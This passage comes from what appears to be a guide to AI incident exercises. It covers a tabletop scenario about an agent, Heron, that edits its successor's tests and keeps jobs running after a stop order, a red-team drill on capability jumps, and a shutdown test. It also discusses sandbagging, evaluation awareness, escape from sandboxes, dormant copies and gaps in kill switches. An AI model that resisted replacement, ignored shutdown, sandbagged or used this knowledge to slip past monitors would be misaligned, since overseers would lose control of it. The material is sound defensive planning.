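Innocent sessions are so much more common than misconduct that even a small false-alarm rate produces far more false flags than real ones. Improving the catch rate therefore helps very little. Even if the monitor caught 99 per cent of misconduct, only 9 per cent of flags would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent instead would raise that share to 47 per cent.

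A second check helps even more if it is independent. If another monitor with the same accuracy also flags the session, the probability rises to about 89 per cent. But two monitors that read the same log, or run on the same model, tend to make the same mistakes, so the second flag may barely raise the probability. When a player proposes getting a second opinion, the facilitator should ask where it would come from.

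The group should also consider whether Heron's session is typical. It concerned the agent's own replacement, and the research lead might argue that misconduct is more common in such sessions. If 1 in 100 of them involved misconduct, the same flag would be correct 48 per cent of the time. Nobody in the room will know the actual rate, but players who disagree about suspending Heron may find that they disagree because they assume different rates.

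As a rough rule, a step is worth taking at 8 per cent if the harm it would prevent in a real case is more than about 12 times the disruption it causes, since the company will take the step about 12 times for each real case. Pausing every flagged session for ten minutes would take up about 180 hours of agent time per 100,000 sessions, or two hours for each real case it catches, which few companies would notice. Copying the logs to storage that no agent can alter is even less disruptive, and in the scenario it could have prevented the trouble at 17:15. The company can also withdraw Heron's credentials for the release system and its permission to edit its successor's tests, then restore both the same afternoon.

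On this evidence alone, it would be hard to justify a two-day, company-wide suspension of Heron, withdrawing the model, or informing a regulator. These steps become reasonable as more evidence arrives, and by 14:50 the group already has some, because Heron's jobs are still running after an order to leave the software alone.

Players should check that any step they call reversible can be undone. Killing a process can destroy the contents of its memory, which investigators may need, while pausing it may preserve them. A pause might also warn an agent that is trying to avoid detection. Because of that risk, players have reason to save the logs and withdraw the credentials first, but they should still act.

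### Accident or adversary

At 17:15, the group decides whether to let Heron return to normal work. The decision depends on whether the group faces an accident or an adversary, which Gruetzemacher defines as a system that intentionally seeks to undermine human control. The circuit-breakers for accidents are meant for a quick reset, in which staff disconnect the system, investigate and restore it. Against an adversary, each step of the response stays in force until staff have verified that the threat is gone.

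Heron's behaviour fits either account. Perhaps it had a standing instruction to tighten any test that let faults through, and nobody thought to exclude the test for its successor. In that case, engineers could correct the instruction and restart Heron that evening. But if Heron was protecting its position, restarting it would return access to a system that may have prepared for the restart. Gruetzemacher describes adversarial systems that leave dormant copies of themselves to revive once people relax their precautions. Cutting off access is the first step in both cases, but the cases differ in who may restore it and on what evidence.

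He also sorts responses into three classes by severity. Class 0 covers measures up to isolating a single data centre, which a developer can generally take without outside help. Class 1 restricts critical infrastructure such as networks, and Class 2 shuts it down widely. Heron belongs in Class 0 for most of the afternoon. It resembles what Gruetzemacher calls a "nuisance rogue", a system that resists shutdown and could do significant harm, but lacks the ability or access to be a serious containment problem. The supplier's message at 18:30 raises the worse possibility that the model has copied itself out. If it is a capable model, there may be little time before it sets up further copies, so the group should return to containment before it drafts any announcement.

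The scheme has limits as a guide for a company because Gruetzemacher designed it for catastrophic events and, as he acknowledges, doesn't explain how to tell an accident from an adversary when an incident is first detected. One of his accidental categories covers systems whose interactions look adversarial without any intent behind them. The players will therefore have to act before they know whether they are dealing with an accident or an adversary.

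A workable rule is to make the first cut-off quick and easy to reverse, and to require independent evidence before restoring access if there is any sign of concealment. Missing logs are one such sign, though they don't prove it. Treating every flagged agent as an adversary would be too cautious. If 8 per cent of flagged agents are guilty, it would keep about eleven innocent agents offline for each guilty one.

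The person who classifies the incident also needs to have no stake in the answer. EDRM (2026), an organisation concerned with electronic evidence, reports that Anthropic attributed a series of 2026 incidents involving Claude models to operational failures and to the harness (the software through which a model uses its tools), rather than to the models' alignment. This may well be correct, but any developer would prefer that conclusion, because a configuration is easier to repair than a model it has already sold. In the exercise, the security lead should classify the incident, and the research lead should have to argue that it was an accident.

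### Scoring and the after-action meeting

For each decision, CISA asks evaluators to record who made it, what they decided, what prompted it, how they reached it and what came of it. Evaluators can then compare these notes with a guide that the planners wrote before the exercise. The guide for the Heron scenario might look like this, with times that each company should set for itself:

| Decision | Who should make it | Minutes allowed | A failure to record |
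|---|---|---|---|
| Open an incident | Incident commander | 10 | The group agrees to watch, but nobody says how |
| Suspend Heron company-wide | The person named in the containment plan | 10 | Players write down different names |
| Accept a delay to the release | Executive | 15 | The deadline is the only reason she gives |
| Choose a model to investigate | Security lead | 15 | Nobody knows which model the assistant runs on |
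| Maintain or lift restrictions | Incident commander and executive | 15 | The group treats missing evidence as proof of innocence |
| Notify outsiders | Executive, on counsel's advice | 20 | Nobody can find the contact or the legal text |

Evaluators should score players on how they handle each decision, not on whether they guess the sealed answer. A group that briefly suspends an agent on reasonable evidence has done well, even if the agent turns out to have been behaving properly. Leaving a misbehaving agent running because nobody could find the containment plan is a bad result, even if the agent causes no harm. Three grades are enough for each decision: the right person made it in time, someone made it late or without authority, or nobody made it. Evaluators should not average the grades across the six decisions, because that would hide a single critical failure.

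The players discuss their performance immediately afterwards, in what emergency managers call a hot wash, while they still remember why they hesitated. The facilitators and evaluators then meet separately to reconcile their notes, and CISA has each of them name three strengths and three weaknesses. They also look for root causes. If the group took 25 minutes to suspend Heron, the players may have been indecisive, or the containment plan may name a job title that the company abolished in the spring.

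The after-action meeting follows the draft report. FEMA has participants agree on corrective actions and track them until they are complete. Each action should be specific enough to track, such as "By 30 November, the head of security will amend the containment plan so that the on-call engineer can suspend any internal agent for two hours without approval," rather than "Clarify escalation." The next quarter's exercise can test that change by simulating a Sunday when only the on-call engineer is available for the first half hour.

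### What talk can test

The tabletop doesn't test the machinery. When the security lead says that he would revoke Heron's credentials, the evaluators learn that he knows it is his job, but not whether the revocation would reach every server or how long it would take. To find out whether its switch works, a company has to use it, as it does in the yearly shutdown test. The tabletop can still supply that test with a list of things to check, because participants have to name a person and a tool for each action they say they would take, and engineers can later verify those claims.

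A tabletop should therefore get credit only for testing authority and judgement. It tests authority better, because the slips at 14:50 show whether everyone gives the same name, and the result would probably be the same in a real incident. Judgement depends more on the setting. An executive who suspends Heron in a meeting room loses no customers, and she knows the facilitator has invited her to be brave.

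## The half-yearly red-team exercise on a capability jump

The half-yearly exercise tests how a company responds when a model turns out to be more capable than its safeguards were designed to handle, whereas the tabletop starts with a model that has done something it shouldn't. A red team works on a real model in an isolated setting and, without warning, reports an unexpected ability. Observers then time how long the company takes to confirm the finding, decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, and put the matching safeguards into force.

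### Three kinds of jump

A capability jump can mean that a model's abilities exceed the company's forecast, that they cross a capability threshold before the safeguards are ready, or that they turn out to be greater than earlier tests showed because nobody had elicited them. Each can happen without the others, so planners should decide which one they are rehearsing.

A gain counts as above forecast only if somebody wrote the forecast down. A past example comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale of general ability. Among models without built-in reasoning, the best score rose by about 6 points a year. On that trend, the best model of mid-December 2024 should have scored about 134, with a 90 per cent prediction interval from 129 to 139. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, scored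 almost 143. Epoch drew the trend line afterwards, knowing which models to leave out, but a company that had made this forecast in advance would have had good reason to declare a jump. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year.

A model that crosses a capability threshold is dangerous, but the company has a jump to respond to only if the safeguards are not yet in place. In OpenAI's framework, as METR sets out, a model at the High level significantly increases existing risks of severe harm and needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level could create an unprecedented kind of threat, so it needs them even during development. A training run can therefore create an emergency at a company that has no plans to release the model. Safeguards take time to build, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes in its report on mitigations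 that some organisations use risk forecasts to schedule this work.

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, memory and repeated attempts. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an unusually clear case. GPT-5.6 Sol had done badly on this benchmark, in which a model plays unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The official test software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to keep working out each game from scratch. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

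OpenAI had an interest in the result because it was recommending settings from its own products, but the benchmark's organisers later measured a similar effect. Anyone who builds better software around a released model could cause this kind of jump months after the developer judged the model safe. Yet only seven of the twelve safety frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 included an intention to draw out a model's full abilities during evaluations.

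### The dispute over sudden abilities

Researchers once disagreed about whether abilities ever appear suddenly. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities" that were absent in small language models, present in larger ones, and impossible to predict by extrapolating from the small ones. Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of metric often created the apparent jump. Many benchmarks give credit only when every part of an answer is right, so steady improvement on the parts looks like the sudden arrival of an ability. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, it completes the task with probability p^20. Its completion rate is then about 1 per cent when p is 80 per cent, 12 per cent when p is 90, 36 per cent when p is 95, and 82 per cent when p is 99.

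Zhengxiao Du and colleagues qualified this reply in 2024. They found that some abilities appeared only once a model's training error had fallen below a certain level, even when they scored the tasks with smoother metrics.

A company preparing for emergencies needs both metrics. An attack on a computer network fails if one essential step fails, so the all-or-nothing score better reflects the actual danger. The success rate at each step can give earlier warning.

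### GPT-6 Astra as a test of the definition

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and has since launched a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, a benchmarking firm's page on the model. Whether Astra was a jump depends heavily on the yardstick:

| Measure | Earlier OpenAI model | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 161.7 (GPT-5.5 Pro, April) | 166 |
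| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | 0.4% (GPT-5.5, April); 7.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol, July) | 62.7% |
| OSWorld 2.0, operating a computer | 65.7% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 72.6% |
| ExploitBench, exploiting software flaws | 78.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 100% |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity rating | High (first used in February) | Critical |

Astra's score on the broad index was close to the trend. Lee reports a score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. A trend of 14 points a year predicts a rise of about 5 points between April and September, and the best OpenAI score rose by about 4. Epoch AI fitted its trend to data from 1 September, two days before the release. That trend predicts a score of 165.3 for the release date, with a 90 per cent prediction interval from 162.0 to 170.8. A model would have to be almost five months ahead of the trend to exceed this interval, so a substantial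 jump could still fall within it.

The results on ARC-AGI-3 are very different. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7 per cent under the standard set-up and describes the model as "a noticeable step-function change". OpenAI's April model had scored close to zero. A rise this steep in under five months probably surprised most people, but nobody can say by how much without a forecast written beforehand.

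The index and the benchmark can both be right. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on Anthropic's evaluations, explains that the index uses item response theory, a statistical method that places models and benchmarks on one scale. In its common form, a model of ability C that takes a benchmark of difficulty D has this expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here, a measures how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. If a is 1, a model five points below the benchmark's difficulty scores under 1 per cent, while a model level with it scores 50 per cent. Five points on the index is about four months of progress, so models can go from almost complete failure to frequent success in that time. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from ARC-AGI-3, but a dangerous ability could follow the same curve.

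An average also hides differences between fields. Lee reports that Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematical part of the index but only 164 on software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. A narrower measure suggests an acceleration. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates the length of task, in human working time, that Astra can complete with a 50% success rate without writing out its reasoning. The estimate is probably 15 to 40 minutes, which would be well above the earlier trend, although the available tasks were too short for a reliable measurement. This ability matters for safety because a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning cannot follow work the model does without it.

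Astra crossed a threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI rates it Critical and calls it "a significant jump in cyber capabilities." Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that the rating means the model can find unknown vulnerabilities and build working exploits against well-defended systems largely by itself. OpenAI says that during testing Astra found and used two unknown flaws in the Google Chrome engine that runs web pages' code.

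The Critical rating came about seven months after OpenAI first launched a model treated as High. That interval is a poor measure of how fast capabilities grew, because each rating covers a broad band and OpenAI applied the February rating as a precaution. Crossing the Critical threshold also does not by itself make Astra a jump in the sense used here. OpenAI had announced it by 2 September and limited the strongest capabilities to vetted users, according to the newsletter The Signal (2026). But a Critical model needs safeguards during development, so the relevant date is when training first produced the ability. Launch-day restrictions don't show whether the safeguards were ready by then.

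The clearest jump came from elicitation. When ARC Prize let Astra keep its reasoning between moves and summarise long conversations, its best score rose from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent, and the run cost less. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7 per cent in this set-up with its reasoning effort set to none. TNW also corrected its own published comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which mixed two set-ups. OpenAI's July experiment had already shown that Sol improved a great deal when it could keep its reasoning.

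A company needs both of Astra's scores. The score from the standard set-up suits forecasts because it allows a fair comparison with earlier models. Threshold decisions should be based on the score from the stronger set-up, because customers and attackers will use the best software they can get.

### Freezing the forecasts

Before the red team starts, people familiar with the model's training write down what they expect it to be able to do. Someone outside both groups, such as the secretary to the board, dates the forecasts, stores them, and doesn't allow later edits.

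Each forecast should be specific enough to be proved wrong. A forecast might read, "On version 3 of the network test, with the June software and 40 runs, the next checkpoint will succeed in 10 to 35 per cent of runs. We are 90 per cent confident." A checkpoint is a saved version of a model in training. The forecast should also specify the model's reasoning effort, because Astra's score in the standard ARC-AGI-3 set-up ranged from 17.5 per cent at low effort to 62.7 per cent at maximum effort. Next to each forecast, the safeguards team enters the date when the matching safeguards will be ready.

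The company must also keep its measure of capability fixed. Epoch's score for GPT-5.6 Sol changed from 161 on one of its pages to 162 on another, a shift larger than Astra's distance from the trend line. Developers revise their own figures too. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that OpenAI raised some of Astra's results after the launch and went on changing others. Such revisions may be proper, but a company that judges an old forecast by a new version of the test can create the appearance of a jump or hide a real one.

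A company can build a private capability index. Anthropic did this by adapting Epoch's method, drawing on about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to a companion page of notes titled *Epoch AI*. Its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones. A private index can cover dangerous abilities that public benchmarks leave out, but outsiders can't easily check a forecast made with it.

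More forecasts also mean more false alarms. Even if the forecasters judge their uncertainty perfectly, a result will exceed the top of a 90 per cent interval 5 per cent of the time. With twelve independent forecasts, the chance of at least one such result is 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46 per cent. If only one measure exceeds its interval, the developer should check that result before declaring a jump.

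Some new abilities won't be on the list. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* warns that standard benchmarks may miss a qualitatively new ability, such as using a computer, even in a model that looks weaker on older tests. The planners can set a rule that if the red team finds an ability relevant to a capability threshold and nobody forecast it, the company treats it as above forecast.

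### Running the exercise

A control group of three or four people knows when the exercise will take place and what the red team has received. Everyone else knows only that it will happen in the next six months. The exercise director leads the control group and should not report to the executive in charge of product releases.

The red team receives a new checkpoint that the company's evaluators haven't tested or a familiar model with stronger elicitation. A new checkpoint is the more realistic test of a surprise in training, but the director can't guarantee that it will contain one. Stronger elicitation is easier to arrange, because the red team can give a model memory, better tools and more attempts than it had when the evaluators last tested it with an ordinary set-up. The director should choose a model that isn't awaiting a release decision, because otherwise the exercise would keep relevant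 evidence from the people making that decision.

The red team might have two weeks. When it finds an ability above the frozen forecast, it reports through the usual channel, at whatever hour it happens to be. It supplies what any evaluator would have after an unexpected result, namely the logs, the score and a short description. Observers then run four clocks in succession:

| Clock | Stops when | A fault it may expose |
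|---|---|---|
| Report | Someone with authority to open an incident reads the finding | Nobody watches the channel at weekends |
| Confirmation | Evaluators outside the red team reproduce the ability on new tasks | No computing capacity is free for the rerun |
| Threshold decision | The person named in the safety framework decides whether the model has crossed | A committee asks for more data and sets no deadline |
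| Safeguards | The red team tries again and fails | Staff have closed one route to the ability and left another open |

Suppose the red team finds the ability at 19:00 on a Thursday. The head of evaluations reads the message at 09:00 on Friday, and her staff reproduce the result by 15:00 on Saturday. The executive decides at 16:00 on Monday that the model has crossed the threshold, and the safeguards withstand the red team by 10:00 on Wednesday. The response takes 135 hours, and for 63 of them the company is waiting for someone to read a message or make a decision. It can cut that delay without scientific advances.

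The observers should also record when staff first restricted access to the model. If two companies both reach their final decision on Monday, the one that limited access on Friday morning is much safer than the one that left the model open all weekend, even though the four clocks show the same times. As in the tabletop, a measure that causes little disruption and is easy to reverse needs less evidence than a permanent one.

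The planners need to decide in advance what counts as confirmation. The Frontier Model Forum describes three common types of assessment. A relative assessment compares a model's benchmark scores with those of an earlier model. A bottleneck assessment tests whether the model can supply a specific skill that attackers lack. In a threat simulation, people or models act out a large part of an attack. Simulations give more direct evidence but take longer, so a company could restrict access after a relative assessment and keep the restrictions in place while it carries out the other two.

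The executive should be able to answer that the model has crossed the threshold, that it hasn't, or that it may have. Without the third answer, an executive under pressure to release a model can treat uncertainty as "no". If the answer is "may have", the company should apply the stronger safeguards until further tests settle the question. The Forum also recommends an appropriate separation between the staff who assess a model and those who develop it. This separation matters most here because the developers' schedule depends on the answer.

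The safeguards clock stops only after another attack, because a fix can come too late or fail to address the weakness, as SpecterOps' clients discovered. For example, an AI developer could add a filter for dangerous requests and find that the same requests still work through an internal tool. The Frontier Model Forum advises testing controls both individually and together, because components that work alone can fail in combination.

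### When the result has to be fabricated

If no new checkpoint is due, or the isolated setting isn't secure enough for strong elicitation, the director can fabricate a result. A believable result imitates a real case, such as a score that triples after a change of settings. The control group prepares the logs, and the red team reports the finding as usual.

The evaluators will try to reproduce the result and fail, because the ability does not exist. The control group can intercept the rerun and return prepared scores so that the exercise continues to the threshold decision, or it can let the rerun fail and observe what people do next. If staff lift every restriction after three unsuccessful attempts, they have accepted very weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. Both versions test reporting, decisions and the installation of safeguards. The after-action report should give the company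 no credit for detecting or confirming the ability.

Someone might enter fabricated data in the model's permanent safety record, or legal counsel might report a false finding based on it to a regulator. The control group should keep a list of every false file, check all messages to outsiders before they are sent, and apply the safeguards to a copy of the production system so that customers don't lose service. The director must be able to stop the exercise at once if a real incident begins.

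Fabrication also erodes trust. Staff who suspect that any shocking result is another exercise may respond slowly to a real one. Developers would reduce this problem by giving staff a standing instruction to treat every finding as real until the control group announces otherwise, and by using fabrication only when the director has no real finding to offer.

### What ten runs can settle

Evaluators often have only a few runs to confirm a finding, because each run can take many hours and a lot of computing power. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a range, a simulated network that models try to attack from start to finish. One checkpoint succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and a later one in 6 of 10.

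The doubling of the success rate is only weak evidence of a jump. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval is 7 to 65 per cent for the earlier checkpoint and 26 to 88 per cent for the later one. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, so a direct test is better. If the two checkpoints were equally good, Fisher's exact test gives a 37 per cent chance of a gap at least this large in either direction. Evaluators would need about 42 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true rise from 30 to 60 per cent.

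Even with ten runs, three successes show that the earlier checkpoint could complete the attack, which is enough for some thresholds. Attackers can also try again, which makes the difference between the checkpoints matter less. If runs are independent, a model that succeeds 30 per cent of the time has an 83 per cent chance of at least one success in five attempts, compared with 99 per cent for a model that succeeds 60 per cent of the time.

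But repeated attempts at the same task are not always independent. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* reports results for SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9 per cent of tasks in one attempt and 68.7 per cent within four. If each attempt at each task had the same independent chance of success, four attempts would have solved about 96 per cent, so Sol evidently failed some tasks repeatedly. Forty runs on one simulated network therefore measure a model's ability on that network very well, but evaluators need several different networks to learn whether the ability is general.

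Failures in a small sample are weak evidence of safety. If a model fails all ten runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 31 per cent. Evaluators need 59 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing an ability that works one time in twenty. The planners should fix the number of runs before the exercise, so that staff who hope for a particular answer can't stop as soon as they get it.

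### Models that recognise a test

A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently. Lynch and colleagues studied a Claude model's conduct when they suppressed this recognition inside it, but a model could also hide a skill. The Frontier Model Forum tells evaluators to check whether a low score reflects a lack of ability, a refusal to answer, or deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging.

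Sandbagging could create a false jump. Suppose a model can complete an attack in 60 per cent of runs, but it recognises half of the runs as tests and fails those on purpose, so its measured success rate is 30 per cent. If the next checkpoint is equally capable but recognises none of the runs as tests, its score will double. The company will report a sudden gain in ability when the model has only stopped recognising the tests.

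This objection weakens a negative result much more than a positive one. A model can deliberately fail at an attack it could complete, but a completed attack is evidence of real capability, provided that the evaluators check the logs for leaked answers or a loophole in the scoring. An exercise that begins with an unexpected success is therefore less vulnerable to evaluation awareness than a safety claim based on a model's failure. Three of the four clocks also measure what people do once they have the finding, so evaluation awareness hardly affects them.

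The red team can look for hidden ability by comparing results across different set-ups and checking whether the model fails easy steps while completing harder ones. It can mix test tasks with records of ordinary work, or train a copy of the model on successful examples to see whether its score rises far more than the training would explain. It can also suppress the model's recognition of tests, as Lynch and colleagues did, although that alters the model and makes the result harder to interpret. If none of these methods reveals anything, a hidden ability is less likely but still possible.

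### Verifying isolation before elicitation

Strong elicitation is hazardous because the red team is trying to make a model as capable as possible, perhaps with some of its usual safeguards turned off. If the test environment fails to contain the model, the exercise may cause the emergency it was meant to rehearse. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, had broken out of a test.

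The red team should therefore wait until a security engineer from outside the team has tried to escape from the isolated setting. She tries to get out through web requests, domain-name lookups, software downloads, shared storage and every tool that the model will use, and she looks for working credentials. Another engineer watches the outgoing traffic from a system that the model can't reach, and both engineers confirm that they can cut the power or the network from outside. The red team can then start with a weaker model, which may find a gap that people missed and would do less damage with it.

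The isolation has to be strong enough to contain a model more capable than the company expects, because the exercise is meant to find such a model. If staff believe a checkpoint is at the High level in cybersecurity, they should test it under the protections they would require for Critical. These protections are a considerable burden and may restrict the red team to fewer tools or a shorter period.

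These checks are needed even if the model behaved well in earlier tests. ARC Prize gave Astra a sandbox, a closed environment where it could write and run its own code, and saw no evidence that the model tried to break out. But Astra was playing puzzle games that it could win from inside the sandbox. A model attacking a simulated network has more reason to look for ways out and is already using the skills it would need.

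If any check fails, the director postpones the red team's work and records the gap as a finding. The company can still rehearse its response that week with a fabricated result while engineers repair the isolation.

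## The yearly shutdown and recovery test

In the tabletop, an executive can suspend Heron just by saying so. The yearly test shows whether the company could actually suspend a model. Engineers switch off a real model and everything that runs on it, other people check that it is off, and staff work without it for several hours. The company then restarts from a version it has reason to trust.

No developer has a single switch for shutting down its AI systems. Powerful systems run across many computers, so companies are experimenting with layers of defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and cut off the resources they need, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) notes that data centres also have backup systems that preserve workloads during an outage. During a shutdown, software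 that automatically restarts failed jobs will undo the engineers' work unless someone turns it off first.

### What "off" means

A full shutdown means stopping all running copies of a model, its agents and its training jobs, verifying that they have stopped, and revoking their access. It has six layers. In the table below, "inference" means running a trained model to produce output.

| Layer | It is off when | How to check |
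|---|---|---|
| User access | Apps, programming interfaces and partner platforms refuse requests for the model | A tester tries with an ordinary customer account |
| Inference | No server produces output from the model | Engineers count output at the servers |
| Agents | Running agents, the sub-agents they started and their queued jobs have all ended | Owners of connected systems look for new activity |
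| Credentials | Every system refuses the keys, passwords and accounts that the agents used | A security engineer tries the old credentials |
| Training runs | Every job that trains the model has saved its state and stopped | Engineers compare the scheduler's records with activity on the chips |
| Outside copies | Cloud and testing partners have stopped theirs | Partners confirm in writing and supply their own records |

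In November 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built a stop system for inference on its research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* says that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Each research job has an identification number. When the job requests output from a model, the inference software checks with a central service whether that number is still authorised. Terminating the job removes the authorisation. Raj reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026) that the 35 seconds arise because the software briefly stores recent results to cope with the volume of requests. If the central service fails, the software denies all requests, which engineers call failing closed.

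OpenAI put the check at the inference layer because its research code is decentralised and changes often, while all its research jobs get model output through a few uniform inference systems. This is sensible, but it covers only one layer. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains that the research program may keep running after it loses authorisation, although it gets no more model output.

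Work that an agent has already handed to another system may also continue. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* notes that stopping an agent may not cancel a payment instruction it has already sent, and doesn't correct changes it has already made to customer records. The article also cites August guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which says emergency controls may need to restrict network access and interrupt the links between agents and the machines running their models, as well as stop the agents' own processes. The NCSC also advises organisations to separate agents, supporting infrastructure and inference services where possible, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. A company that has done so can cut off one of them without losing the others.

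Credentials are easy to forget because they outlast the program that used them. If engineers end Heron's process but leave its credentials valid, the next program to start with those credentials will have the same power over the release system. SANS asks companies how long they would need to rotate every credential, human and non-human (that is, replace each one so that the old one stops working), and when they last actually did so. Many companies could probably only estimate the time needed, and the yearly test would measure it.

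Shutting down copies outside the developer depends on other organisations. Cloud companies may serve the model to their own customers, and testing organisations may have a copy or a special account. The developer needs contracts that oblige these organisations to stop using or serving the model on request, at any hour, and a staffed phone number for reaching each of them.

A developer can't fully shut down a model once it has published the weights, the files that contain everything the model learned in training. It can close its own service and ask websites to remove the files, but it can't recall the copies that other people have downloaded. The developer should state this plainly in the test report and acknowledge that no drill can restore its ability to stop the model.

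### The cost of a slow or incomplete stop

Anthropic has given a figure of about 30,000 agents running at once, which allows a rough calculation of what a slow stop would cost. The stop times here are illustrative and don't describe any company's performance. If all the agents keep working until the stop takes effect, then:

further work in agent-hours = number of agents × stop time in hours

| Time from order to stop | Further work by 30,000 agents |
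|---|---|
| 35 seconds | about 290 agent-hours |
| 5 minutes | 2,500 agent-hours |
| 20 minutes | 10,000 agent-hours |
| 1 hour | 30,000 agent-hours |

If the agents stop at a steady rate over the 20 minutes instead of all at the end, the total falls to 5,000 agent-hours. The table also leaves out the time taken to decide on the order. If an executive hesitates for an hour, the agents can do about a hundred times as much work as they can during a 35-second stop, so a company with a fast switch may gain more from practising the decision than from making the switch faster.

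A stop can also be quick but incomplete. If it is 99.9 per cent complete, 30 of the 30,000 agents are still running. They would need two weeks to do as much work as the whole fleet does in 20 minutes, so the slow stop is worse in terms of the amount of work done. But everyone knows that agents are still working during a slow stop, whereas these 30 carry on after staff believe the emergency is over.

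Random spot checks are a poor way to find the surviving agents. Checkers would have to examine about 2,850 of the 30,000 agents for a 95 per cent chance of finding even one survivor, or 28,500 if only one agent were still running. It is much easier to count activity at points every agent must pass through, such as the inference servers, provided the company has confirmed that no model runs anywhere else.

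### Scope, abort rules and safeguards

The test should take one model through all six layers, preferably the model that most of the company's internal agents use. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, says that before the test, security teams should know who may activate the kill switch, what it stops, how the business will carry on at reduced capacity, and what evidence they need before agents get their autonomy back. Planners can put the answers in a one- or two-page scope document. Any question they can't answer counts as a finding, even before the test begins.

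A company may lack the authority to shut down a system even when the technology works. *The Law of Stop*, a paper by Oren Perez described in Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*, analysed 1,213 AI incidents and found that roughly 80 per cent had no usable stop. Perez argues that in four out of five of those cases the missing element was legal rather than technical. Most of these incidents probably bear little resemblance to an emergency at a frontier developer, but the point still applies. Counsel should check beforehand that the company's contracts allow it to interrupt service, and the scope document should name the person who gives the order and a deputy.

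Abort rules define when the test director must end the test and restore service. Triggers might include a hospital losing a service it relies on, a cooling system failing, or the replacement model reaching 90 per cent of its capacity. But if the test turns up evidence of a real loss of control, such as agents that nobody can account for, the director should declare an incident and keep the model off. Staff need to learn this exception in advance, because the natural reaction to a drill that goes wrong is to restore service.

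Customers need notice of the test and something to use in the meantime, usually an earlier model. The company should also agree on a list of customers whose service it won't interrupt, such as emergency services, and move them to another model beforehand. The test report should record every exemption, because the company hasn't shown that it can stop the exempted parts of the system.

Moving the remaining users to a replacement model can itself cause an outage. Suppose two models have equal capacity and each uses 70 per cent of it. If the company stops one and sends its users to the other, demand on the second model rises to 140 per cent of its capacity. ilert's *Postmortem Library*, an alerting-software vendor's collection of outage summaries, similarly concludes from an OpenAI outage in July 2026 that a company has to prove its remaining infrastructure can carry the complete workload. Engineers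 should also reduce the model's load in blocks and warn the electricity supplier, because a large data centre can disturb the local grid if its demand drops all at once.

### From the order to a verified stop

The executive gives the order through the channel she would use in an emergency. The engineers on duty know the week of the test but not the hour. Timing starts when she gives the order, so the result includes the time spent finding the runbook, the written shutdown instructions.

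The agents also receive the order, in a form they can verify. In a drill, the company can wait two minutes before enforcing the stop and count how many agents stop on their own. This is a useful measure of shutdown resistance under working conditions, but the shutdown must not depend on the agents' cooperation. In a real emergency, engineers would skip the wait.

They then take the model down in steps, and an observer times each one:

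1. Freeze the queues and switch off automatic restarts, so that no new work begins.
2. Deny inference to agents.
3. Revoke the agents' credentials.
4. Save and stop the training runs.
5. Close user access.
6. Tell cloud and testing partners to stop their copies.

This sequence leaves the greatest disruption to customers until near the end, which suits a drill. It also shows what each step achieves. Several security chiefs told the Cloud Security Alliance that when they tested a kill switch, they found that some AI services couldn't stop immediately and needed a series of isolation steps. A severe emergency might require all six steps at once, so the company should rehearse that too in some years. The steps can interfere with each other. For example, engineers who revoke credentials in a hurry may lock themselves out of machines they still have to stop.

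People who did not carry out the stop should verify it, using records that the agents could not have altered. A dashboard that shows no activity is weak evidence, since connected systems may still be processing earlier instructions. Total computer use can also mislead. When OpenAI restricted its Astra-class models in August 2026, their share of the company's graphics processors fell by 59.2 per cent in a week, but other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Total use would have shown almost no change. The checkers therefore have to establish which model is running on each group of chips. OpenAI continually looks for models running outside Control Room, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает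 ИИ-модель*.

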